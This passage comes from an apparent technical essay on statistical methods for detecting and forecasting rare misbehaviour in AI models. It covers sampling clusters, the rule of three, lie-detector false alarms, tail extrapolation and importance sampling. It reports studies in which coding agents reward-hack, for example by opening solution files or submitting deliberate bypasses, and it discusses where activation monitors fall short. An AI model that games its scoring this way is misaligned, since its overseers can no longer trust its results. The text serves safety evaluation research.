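The top row is the same for all three behaviours, although the first is far more clustered than the last, because each answer in that row comes from a different, independently chosen prompt. In that case, only a behaviour's overall rate matters. Clustering changes the chance of a miss only when several observations share a cluster.

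In this model, the intraclass correlation between two answers to the same prompt is almost exactly q if susceptible prompts are rare. Repeating a prompt any number of times therefore can't give more information than about 1/q independent answers. That limit is two answers if a susceptible prompt triggers the behaviour half the time, and 100 if it does so 1% of the time.

Sampling several answers to the same prompt makes more sense when new prompts take a lot of resources to produce. If a prompt takes ten times the resources of an answer, the best number of answers per prompt is three for an elicitation probability of 50%, and about 40 for 1%. Researchers also use repeats to find out whether a prompt that elicited the behaviour once does so reliably.

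*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured how alike repeated runs are in task success, though not in misbehaviour. Models with web search were run 64 times on each question from GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tools. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.304, for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, to 0.774, for GPT-5 on easier ones. Any number of runs on one question would be worth at most about 3.3 independent runs at the lower correlation and 1.3 at the higher.

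For a fixed total of B runs on n tasks, Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance of the average score as:

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/B

Here σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² is the variance between runs of one task. Only the left term depends on how the runs are divided among tasks, and it shrinks as n grows. If σ_b² is five times σ_w², running 100 tasks 4 times each gives a 68% lower standard error than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

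However, their recommended confidence interval treats all runs as independent. With 64 runs per task and a correlation of 0.6, its margin would be about six times too small for predicting performance on new tasks.

### Users, templates and tasks

The same reasoning applies to any group of observations with a shared cause, such as one user's messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A sample of every message sent by 1,000 random users in a week would include no such user 50% of the time. A sample of 10,000 random messages would include no such message only 37% of the time, and would take less reading if the average user sends more than ten messages a week.

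Templates make a test look larger than it is. Suppose researchers write 20 templates and fill each with 50 different subjects, for 1,000 prompts. If the behaviour depends only on the wording and 1 template in 100 triggers it, they will miss it 82% of the time, however many subjects they add.

Tasks for agents are often the scarcest kind of cluster. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 20 programming projects, each of which would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. A single run can cost hundreds of dollars. If 1 project in 50 could lead agents to misbehave, a random set of 20 would have a 67% chance of containing no such project, and repeated runs on that set would not change this.

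Desai and colleagues also provide some evidence that misbehaviour is clustered. They looked for reward hacking, where an agent tries to get credit for a task by exploiting how it is scored. They ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each project, for a total of 1,300 runs. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards a shortcut, such as opening a file with the solution. In 10.2%, it submitted work with a deliberate bypass, though none of the 132 bypasses got past the final checks.

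Attempts were concentrated in projects that involved rebuilding existing software. Their frequency also varied greatly by model. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its 200 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. In a separate analysis of 526 failed runs, 81 involved reward hacking. GPT-5.5 with one kind of agent software accounted for 24 of these 81 runs (30%) but only 42 of the 526 failures (8%).

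Two other benchmarks point in the same direction. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Judges classified the submitted solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of decisions overall, but the rate depended on the kind of task:

| Task family | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Overlapping entities | 82.5% |
| Near-duplicate data | 72.5% |
| Data with no signal to learn | 16.3% |

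If we treat these three families as the whole population, the differences between them account for about 35% of the variance, an intraclass correlation of 0.35. Part of the gap comes from how reward hacking was defined. On tasks with no signal, agents often read the test set answers, but the judges were told not to count reading them alone as reward hacking if the submitted solution didn't use them.

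*EvilGenie* (2025) found that all the models tested cheated far more often on nine ambiguous programming problems than on 145 unambiguous ones. A researcher who ran only 20 of the 154 problems, chosen at random, would have a 28% chance of leaving out every ambiguous one.

All three studies concern fairly common misbehaviour, which a few dozen runs would usually reveal in the most susceptible models. They make it plausible that rare misbehaviour also clusters by task, but they don't measure how strongly.

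If a behaviour is concentrated in a few types of prompt, it might be efficient to test every type briefly and then use the rest of the budget on the most suspicious ones. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) analysed this two-stage approach for a different problem, deciding which of two models people prefer. The approach helped only when the signal was concentrated in a few prompt types. In most comparisons the signal was spread out, and sampling every type in proportion to how common it was worked better.

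A rare behaviour could easily be concentrated enough, but the brief test also has to detect it. Lee's guideline would give about 46 trials for each of 100 prompt types. If the behaviour occurs in only one type and affects 10% of answers there, the brief test has a 99% chance of detecting it. If it affects 1% of answers there, the test has a 63% chance of missing it, and the second stage may then focus on the wrong types.

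### What a clean sample rules out

A rare behaviour often never appears in the sample. If its true rate is p, the chance of no occurrences in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) for small p. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, since ln 0.05 is −2.996. So after n trials with no occurrences, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

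If the true rate were above this limit, a sample of that size would contain at least one occurrence more than 95% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below the limit also depends on how likely different rates seemed beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

The rule of three assumes independent trials. Suppose feature B never fires in 1,000 documents, which happens 13.5% of the time. Applied to documents, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.3%, which is above B's true document rate of 0.2%. Applied to the million tokens in those documents, it gives a limit of 0.0003%, which is about 1/33 of B's true token rate.

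Bandana Kaur applies the rule to safety testing in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave badly. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used test, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or 1 in 174. For zero in 2,100, the largest test Kaur reviewed, the limit is 0.14%.

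Kaur also calculated how often a model with a given harm rate would pass a test without a single harmful answer, which the paper calls false certification:

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
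| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Existing tests are therefore adequate for fairly common harms. At a rate of 1%, it takes 299 prompts to keep the chance of false certification below 5%, and seven of the eight tests Kaur reviewed have that many. At a rate of 0.1%, it takes 2,995 prompts, and none of the eight has that many.

A clean result can also be weighed as evidence. Suppose someone considers it equally likely that a model's harm rate is 0.1% or half that. After 520 prompts with no harmful answer, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by:

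(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

If the sample contains no harmful answers, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%. If it contains exactly one, that probability rises to 61%. When the two candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, a sample with no harmful answers is much stronger evidence and lowers the probability of the higher rate to about 7%.

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but people often write them in families from a shared template. Kaur's correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect. With families of 25 prompts and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper limit after a clean result rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.9%.

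Kaur calls this correction a rough approximation, and it can be very rough for bursty features. B's design effect of 99 makes a million tokens equivalent to about 10,100 independent ones, and a sample of that size would miss B 36% of the time. The true miss rate for 1,000 documents is 13.5%. The correction overstates the risk because much of B's variance comes from whether it fires five times or two hundred in a document, and one firing is enough to detect it.

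Kaur recommends a beta-binomial instead, since it models the dependence directly. But a beta-binomial with B's token rate and intraclass correlation gives only a 1.3% chance of a miss, because it predicts too many documents with a few firings. An average and a correlation aren't enough to determine how often a sample will contain no firings. Researchers should use the document rate if they can estimate it.

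In the Claude 2 example described earlier, four of 328 prompts led to a harmful answer. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its five answers was harmful, between 4 and 20 answers could have been harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total.

Collecting five answers per prompt was a reasonable way to find prompts that often produce the behaviour. A prompt that produces it half the time has a 97% chance of doing so at least once in five answers, but one that produces it 5% of the time has only a 23% chance. Collecting one answer to each of 1,640 different prompts would have taken the same number of answers and revealed about 2.6 times as many of the prompts that produce the behaviour half the time.

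A skilled attacker may be much more informative than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose an attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Kaur calculates that one failed campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers when the candidate harm rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the attacker tries a hundred prompts and adapts each to the last answer, the whole sequence counts as one trial. An independent repeat has to start from scratch with a different attacker or random seed.

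Even a large independent sample is of little use if it comes from the wrong population. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular safety tests with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the tests scored about 0.18 for text similarity with each other but only 0.057 with the real queries. The tests could still be realistic, because deliberate attacks may look more like them than ordinary queries do. But the rule of three gives an upper limit on the behaviour's rate only for prompts like those in the test, and applying that limit to real use requires a separate argument.

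### Does a firing mean the behaviour is there?

So far, we have mostly used the feature as a proxy for the behaviour, but either can occur without the other. An SAE may have no feature for the behaviour, especially if its training data contained few examples, and then a larger sample doesn't help. A feature may also fire when people merely discuss the behaviour.

To measure how often a feature misses the behaviour, researchers need documents known to contain it. If the feature fires in all of 59 independent examples, they can be 95% confident that it fires in at least 95% of documents like those. A behaviour rare enough to need a monitor has few natural examples, but researchers can stage some or train a model to misbehave. The feature may respond differently to the real behaviour, however. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build reference models with a known dangerous capability but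 almost never report how often their tests detect it.

Measuring false alarms requires harmless documents on the same subject as the rare behaviour. For a deception feature, these could include fiction about liars, advice on avoiding scams and honest answers to questions about lying. Random web pages would be too easy to distinguish from actual deception.

Most recent evidence on SAE-based detectors comes from experiments on lying. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a detector that uses 1,598 SAE features whose descriptions contained words such as "lie" and "deceit". The detector is a logistic regression trained on each feature's maximum, minimum and average over a response. It caught most lies while wrongly flagging 0.1% of honest responses, but to catch more than 99% of lies it had to wrongly flag over 10% of honest responses.

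Those are good results, but at a low base rate most alarms would still be false. The predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct:

predictive value = d × TPR / [d × TPR + (1 − d) × FPR]

Here d is the share of conversations with the behaviour, TPR is the share of those that the detector flags, and FPR is the share of other conversations that it flags. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous lie, and the detector flags 60% of those conversations and 0.1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it flags 60 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so the predictive value is 5.7%. At the setting that catches 99% of lies and flags 10% of honest conversations, it flags 99 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so the predictive value is 0.1%.

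A predictive value of 5.7% can still be very useful. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen alarms has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one dangerous lie, compared with 1% for 100 randomly chosen conversations. Real conversations would probably produce more false alarms than in this calculation, because the experiment scored single responses, and the detector could raise a false alarm on any response in a long conversation.

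SAE features may also not be the best input for such a detector. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared them with ordinary activations from one layer of Gemma 2 27B. Detectors using SAE features usually scored the same or slightly lower. The main exception was a test in which deception overlapped with other safety-related signals, where SAE features improved some scores. The SAE seems to have preserved the information about deception without making it easier to use.

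Features have a clearer advantage when nobody has labelled examples, which is common for rare behaviours. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested single neurons instead of SAE features. They chose neurons by reading what made them fire and how they affected the model's output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. However, a neuron that detects harmful text may also fire when the model's behaviour is harmless. For example, a neuron that detects text about weapons may fire equally in a history lesson.

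Experiments with instructed lying have a similar limitation. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found a few SAE features that were strongly active under one kind of instruction, truthful or deceptive, and nearly inactive under the other. A feature that is active under deceptive instructions might represent either lying or having been told to lie. It might therefore never fire when a model deceives its users without being told to.

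Some evidence comes from behaviour that nobody asked for. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it efficiently enough for real-time use. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Reward hacking is also common enough to supply many examples for training and testing, unlike the behaviours that are hardest to sample.

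Reviewers can also fail to recognise the behaviour. Desai and colleagues used a language model to help examine every run for reward hacking, and they describe their rates as lower limits because some cheating leaves no trace in the record of the run. Monitors that read activations might catch some of those cases. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic is increasingly interested in such monitors partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic already uses them in production, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits.

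Finding what a detector misses by reading unflagged conversations takes a very large sample. In the lie example, the detector missed 40 dangerous conversations per million. If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing, then by the rule of three, there could still be up to 3,000 missed cases per million, which is 30 times the total number of dangerous conversations. To show that the detector misses fewer than 40 per million, they would have to read about 75,000 unflagged conversations without finding any. For a behaviour this rare, most of the evidence about misses has to come from staged or previously known examples.

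## Forecasting and searching when the behaviour is too rare to sample

A behaviour that appears in 1 of every 10 million messages would occur about 100 times in a billion messages, but a test of a million messages would miss it 90% of the time. A test would need about 30 million messages for a 95% chance of including it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's answer and has a new model write another. OpenAI doesn't expect this method to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

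Researchers have two main ways around this limit. They can extrapolate from how close the tested prompts came to producing the behaviour, or deliberately make the behaviour more common and correct for the increase afterwards.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A prompt that produced a harmless answer may still have come close to producing a harmful one. Its elicitation probability could be 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion, and a single harmless answer looks the same in both cases. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast the riskiest of n future prompts from a much smaller evaluation set of M prompts:

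1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each prompt in the evaluation set.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Sort the scores. The share of all prompts that score at least as high as the i-th highest is roughly i/(M + 1).
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

5. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, and convert that score back to a probability:

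ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n)))

The line is fitted to only ten prompts because typical prompts provide little information about extreme ones. The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that also includes the extremal index. For many distributions, the share of values above a high level falls exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. For other distributions, the logarithm follows a curve, and the theory can't establish in advance which kind of distribution a model's scores will follow.

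Here is an invented example. Suppose the ten highest scores among 1,000 prompts give a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. The forecasts are:

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

Even the riskiest prompt in the evaluation set would probably produce no harmful answer in 1,000 attempts, but the line forecasts that the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would produce one in about 60 attempts.

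Measuring a probability of 0.01% by repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of answers per prompt. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided this by choosing a specific harmful answer and calculating its probability from the model's token probabilities, which takes a single pass through the model. This method leaves out every other wording of the same harmful information.

### How accurate the forecasts were

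For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four versions of Anthropic's Claude, they then used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time.

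The paper compares the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The baseline underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the baseline. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of well over 1,000 on average.

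Forecasts were more accurate when the probabilities were larger. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting shutdown, under many system prompts (the developer's standing instructions). The average forecast error was about 15%. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 full answers to each prompt instead of using the shortcut. When no evaluation prompt had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later prompt did, the forecast was also above 50% in three quarters of cases.

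The line tends to overestimate, since it underestimates only 34% of the time and an unbiased method would do so half the time. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces part of this to step 3. On a logarithmic scale, the highest scores are on average slightly rarer than i/(M + 1) implies, and the gap is largest for the very highest. The fitted scores therefore rise too quickly as prompts get rarer. Other formulas for step 3 can remove this bias, but not the random error.

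### When the riskiest prompts are related

Elicitation probabilities vary between prompts as word rates vary between documents, so the same mixture models apply, with prompts replacing documents and answers replacing tokens. Plain sampling estimates the average elicitation probability, but the riskiest prompt depends on the upper tail. Two behaviours from the previous section each occur in 1 answer in 10,000. If every prompt has the same elicitation probability, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts has a probability of 0.01%. If 1 prompt in 5,000 elicits the behaviour half the time, the riskiest of 10,000 probably has a probability of 50%. In that second case, an evaluation set of 1,000 prompts would probably contain no susceptible prompts. The line would then pass through ten harmless prompts, and extending it would not help predict the behaviour of the susceptible ones.

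Related prompts cause a different problem. Suppose the 1,000 evaluation prompts are 20 templates filled in 50 ways each, and the ten riskiest all come from one template. Their elicitation probabilities will probably be similar, say from 0.009% to 0.01%. A line through the highest and lowest forecasts only 0.012% for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts, compared with 1.7% in the earlier example, even though the highest probability in the evaluation set is 0.01% in both. The ten points show how much the risk varies within one template, which gives almost no information about how risky a new template could be.

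One remedy is to keep only the riskiest prompt from each template and count templates instead of prompts in steps 3 and 5. But 20 templates would be too few for a forecast about thousands of new ones. A researcher can also refit the line with each template left out in turn. If removing one template changes the forecast a lot, the forecast depends on a single cluster.

Jones and colleagues' main test was less affected by this problem because a model generated the prompts for each question independently from the same instructions. The test therefore didn't cover what happens when real users' prompts come in clusters.

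Schwarzer and Niekum tested the missing-cluster problem. They instructed a small model never to reveal a password, then gave it two types of prompt designed to extract the password. The more effective type made up only 0.32% of the prompts. An evaluation set of 44 prompts would miss this type about 87% of the time, while a deployment set of 891 would almost certainly include it. Forecasts from such evaluation sets were usually too low.

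The researchers also used prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They defined the risk as the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Either a missing cluster or a tail that bends upwards could explain this.

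If common prompts carry no information about a rare type, a better forecasting formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum instead fine-tuned the model so that its riskiest prompts would fall closer to the line. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made the model much less likely to reveal the password. In a version without safeguards, the forecast also improved, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

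### Drawing answers from a modified model

Importance sampling can measure very small elicitation probabilities without tens of thousands of answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws answers from a modified version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weights each answer to correct for the modification.

Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x to a prompt, and Q(x) the probability that the modified model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. With k answers from the modified model, the estimate is:

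p̂ = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the modified model counts as a thousandth of an answer. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, because Q cancels out:

Σ Q(x) × h(x) P(x)/Q(x) = Σ h(x) P(x) = p

Both sums run over all possible answers. The cancellation works only if Q(x) is above zero for every harmful answer the original model could give. If the modified model can never give one of those answers, the estimate leaves that answer out.

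Being right on average isn't enough if single estimates vary wildly. The variance is:

[Σ h(x) P(x)²/Q(x) − p²] / k

It becomes very large when some harmful answers are much less likely under the modified model than under the original. Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of 0.01%, so p is 0.02%. The modified model gives the first kind half the time but the second kind only 0.001% of the time. An answer of the first kind then has a weight of 0.0002, and one of the second kind has a weight of 10.

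In 99.5% of runs with 500 answers, the second kind never appears and the estimate is about 0.01%, half the true value. In nearly all the other runs, it appears once and the estimate is about 2%, a hundred times too high. A typical run would look reliable, with about 250 harmful answers and a calculated margin of error of about 9%. As with bursty features, the calculated error is too small because the sample lacks a rare cluster.

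Angell and colleagues made their modified models by shifting the original's internal activations towards the unwanted behaviour. A stronger shift produces more harmful answers but also takes the modified model further from the original, which can increase the variance. They searched for a version that balanced these two effects. They also had ways to blend the original model back in, so that every answer the original could give remained possible.

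They tested five models on 313 harmful requests and compared the estimates with those from sampling 10,000 answers to each request from the original model. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers for similar accuracy, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 answers. With plain sampling, 500 answers would have a 5% chance of including a behaviour that rare.

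It is harder to check whether the method works for much rarer behaviours. If the true probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that none of the 10,000 comparison answers will be harmful, and the researchers left requests with no harmful answers in the sample out of the comparison. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which developers have but outside testers may not.

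The judge, a language model that decides which answers are harmful, also limits the estimate's accuracy. If it wrongly labels 1 in 1,000 of the original model's harmless answers as harmful, the estimate for a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will be about eleven times too high. Drawing more answers won't fix this, because the weights correct for the use of the modified model, not for the judge's errors.

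### From one prompt to many

Importance sampling of answers measures the risk of prompts that researchers already have. To test the effect of wording, Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the riskiest rewrite. Prompts with the same meaning can therefore differ greatly in risk, and testing a cluster of rewrites may reveal much more about that risk than testing one prompt.

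The researchers then used 30% of the rewrites to predict the risk of the remaining 70%. If F is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is:

1 − Fⁿ

The predictions were accurate, but the split was random, so almost every request had rewrites on both sides. The test shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of familiar requests. Testing it on new requests would require keeping all 25 rewrites of each request on the same side of the split.

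The formula also assumes that new prompts are independent. If 1 prompt in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts does so is 63%. If the prompts instead arrive in groups of 25 that either all exceed it or all stay below it, the chance is only 3.9%, but each group that exceeds it brings 25 risky prompts at once. The extremal index again measures this clustering, and here it is 1/25.

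Earlier work tried to find the rare prompts themselves. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random input would make a small model output a particular token next. They established the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, by running each model on more than 4 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

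They compared two approaches. Importance sampling over inputs searches for inputs that favour the token and reweights them. The other approach fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and extrapolates into its tail, so it doesn't need to find any input that produces the token. Importance sampling did better, and both beat plain sampling.

The researchers in that study drew every token independently, so the inputs, like feature A, had no bursts. Real prompts have subjects, and dangerous prompts may be concentrated in a few subjects. Producing a single token is also much simpler than the behaviours that worry safety researchers, such as carrying out a plan.

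A search can also fail completely. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that produces the token and returns an estimate of zero. Such a zero means only that the search failed. The main activation-based alternative avoids zeros but tends to overestimate the probability, which may be preferable if missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

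Parulekar and Liu's own method divides the search into steps, as do Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. If each level of severity includes all the more severe ones, then:

P(most severe) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × P(level 3 | level 2) × …

Four steps with a probability of 10% each give a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. At each level, Eshra and colleagues keep the prompts with the most severe results and make small random changes to them, rejecting any new prompt whose result falls below that level. They used this method to estimate how often twelve models would produce extremely long answers, and how often ten of those models would produce extremely repetitive ones. They needed as few as 200 model runs per estimate.

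The method works without access to the model's internals, but the behaviour must come in degrees. It works best if moderately bad prompts lead gradually to the worst ones, and it could miss an isolated cluster of bad prompts, such as those containing a secret trigger phrase. Eshra and colleagues caution that the probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour would occur in real use, because the prompts are strings of tokens generated from random numbers.

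### Searching near known bursts

Investigators who want more examples of a behaviour can start with conversations that resemble known cases. Burstiness makes this efficient, much as similar news stories helped Church predict where a word would appear. For a dangerous behaviour, investigators could read other conversations by the same user, on the same subject, or with the same features active.

Cases found this way are a poor guide to how common the behaviour is. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on OpenAI's method, compares two sets of prompts from real use. One contains prompts that had caused misbehaviour before, and the other is a uniform random sample of user messages with the conversations before them.

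They used each set to predict whether types of prohibited content would become more or less common with a new model. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the selected prompts predicted the right direction 54% of the time, which is close to chance, compared with 92% for the random sample. One likely reason is that prompts chosen for an old model's failures don't cover the new model's.

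An estimate from a random sample can also be badly wrong if the test conditions are unrealistic. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. The difference arose mainly because the simulation didn't fully reproduce the conditions of real use.

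Investigators can search selectively and still estimate a frequency if they record each conversation's chance of being chosen. Suppose a million conversations include 2,000 with the behaviour, as for feature B, and that 10,000 of the million resemble known cases. Reviewers read 1,000 from each group:

| | Resemble known cases | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Conversations with the behaviour | 1,500 | 500 |
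| Conversations read | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected number of cases found | 150 | 0.5 |
| Weight of each case found | 10 | 990 |

The reviewers find the behaviour in about 7.5% of the conversations they read, 38 times the true rate of 0.2%. To correct this, they divide each case by πᵢ, the chance that the conversation had of being read, and divide the total by the number of conversations N:

estimated rate = (1/N) Σ 1/πᵢ

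The sum covers only the cases they found. On average it gives (150 × 10 + 0.505 × 990)/1,000,000, or 0.2%. The weights correspond to the ratio P/Q in importance sampling. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can produce a probability estimate if these ratios can be calculated. Human attackers usually can't supply them, because nobody knows how likely an attacker was to think of a particular prompt.

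The best way to divide the reading depends on the goal:

| Conversations read | Expected cases found | Relative standard error of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 4 | 50% |
| 1,000 similar to known cases, 1,000 others | 150 | 36% |
| 280 similar to known cases, 1,720 others | 43 | 29% |

Reviewers find more cases by reading more of the similar conversations, but most of the uncertainty about the rate comes from the other conversations. If they read 1,000 from each group, there is a 60% chance that they find no case among the others, in which case they estimate a rate of about 0.15%. If they read only conversations that resemble known cases, the other 990,000 have no chance of being chosen, so weighting cannot account for the 500 cases among them.
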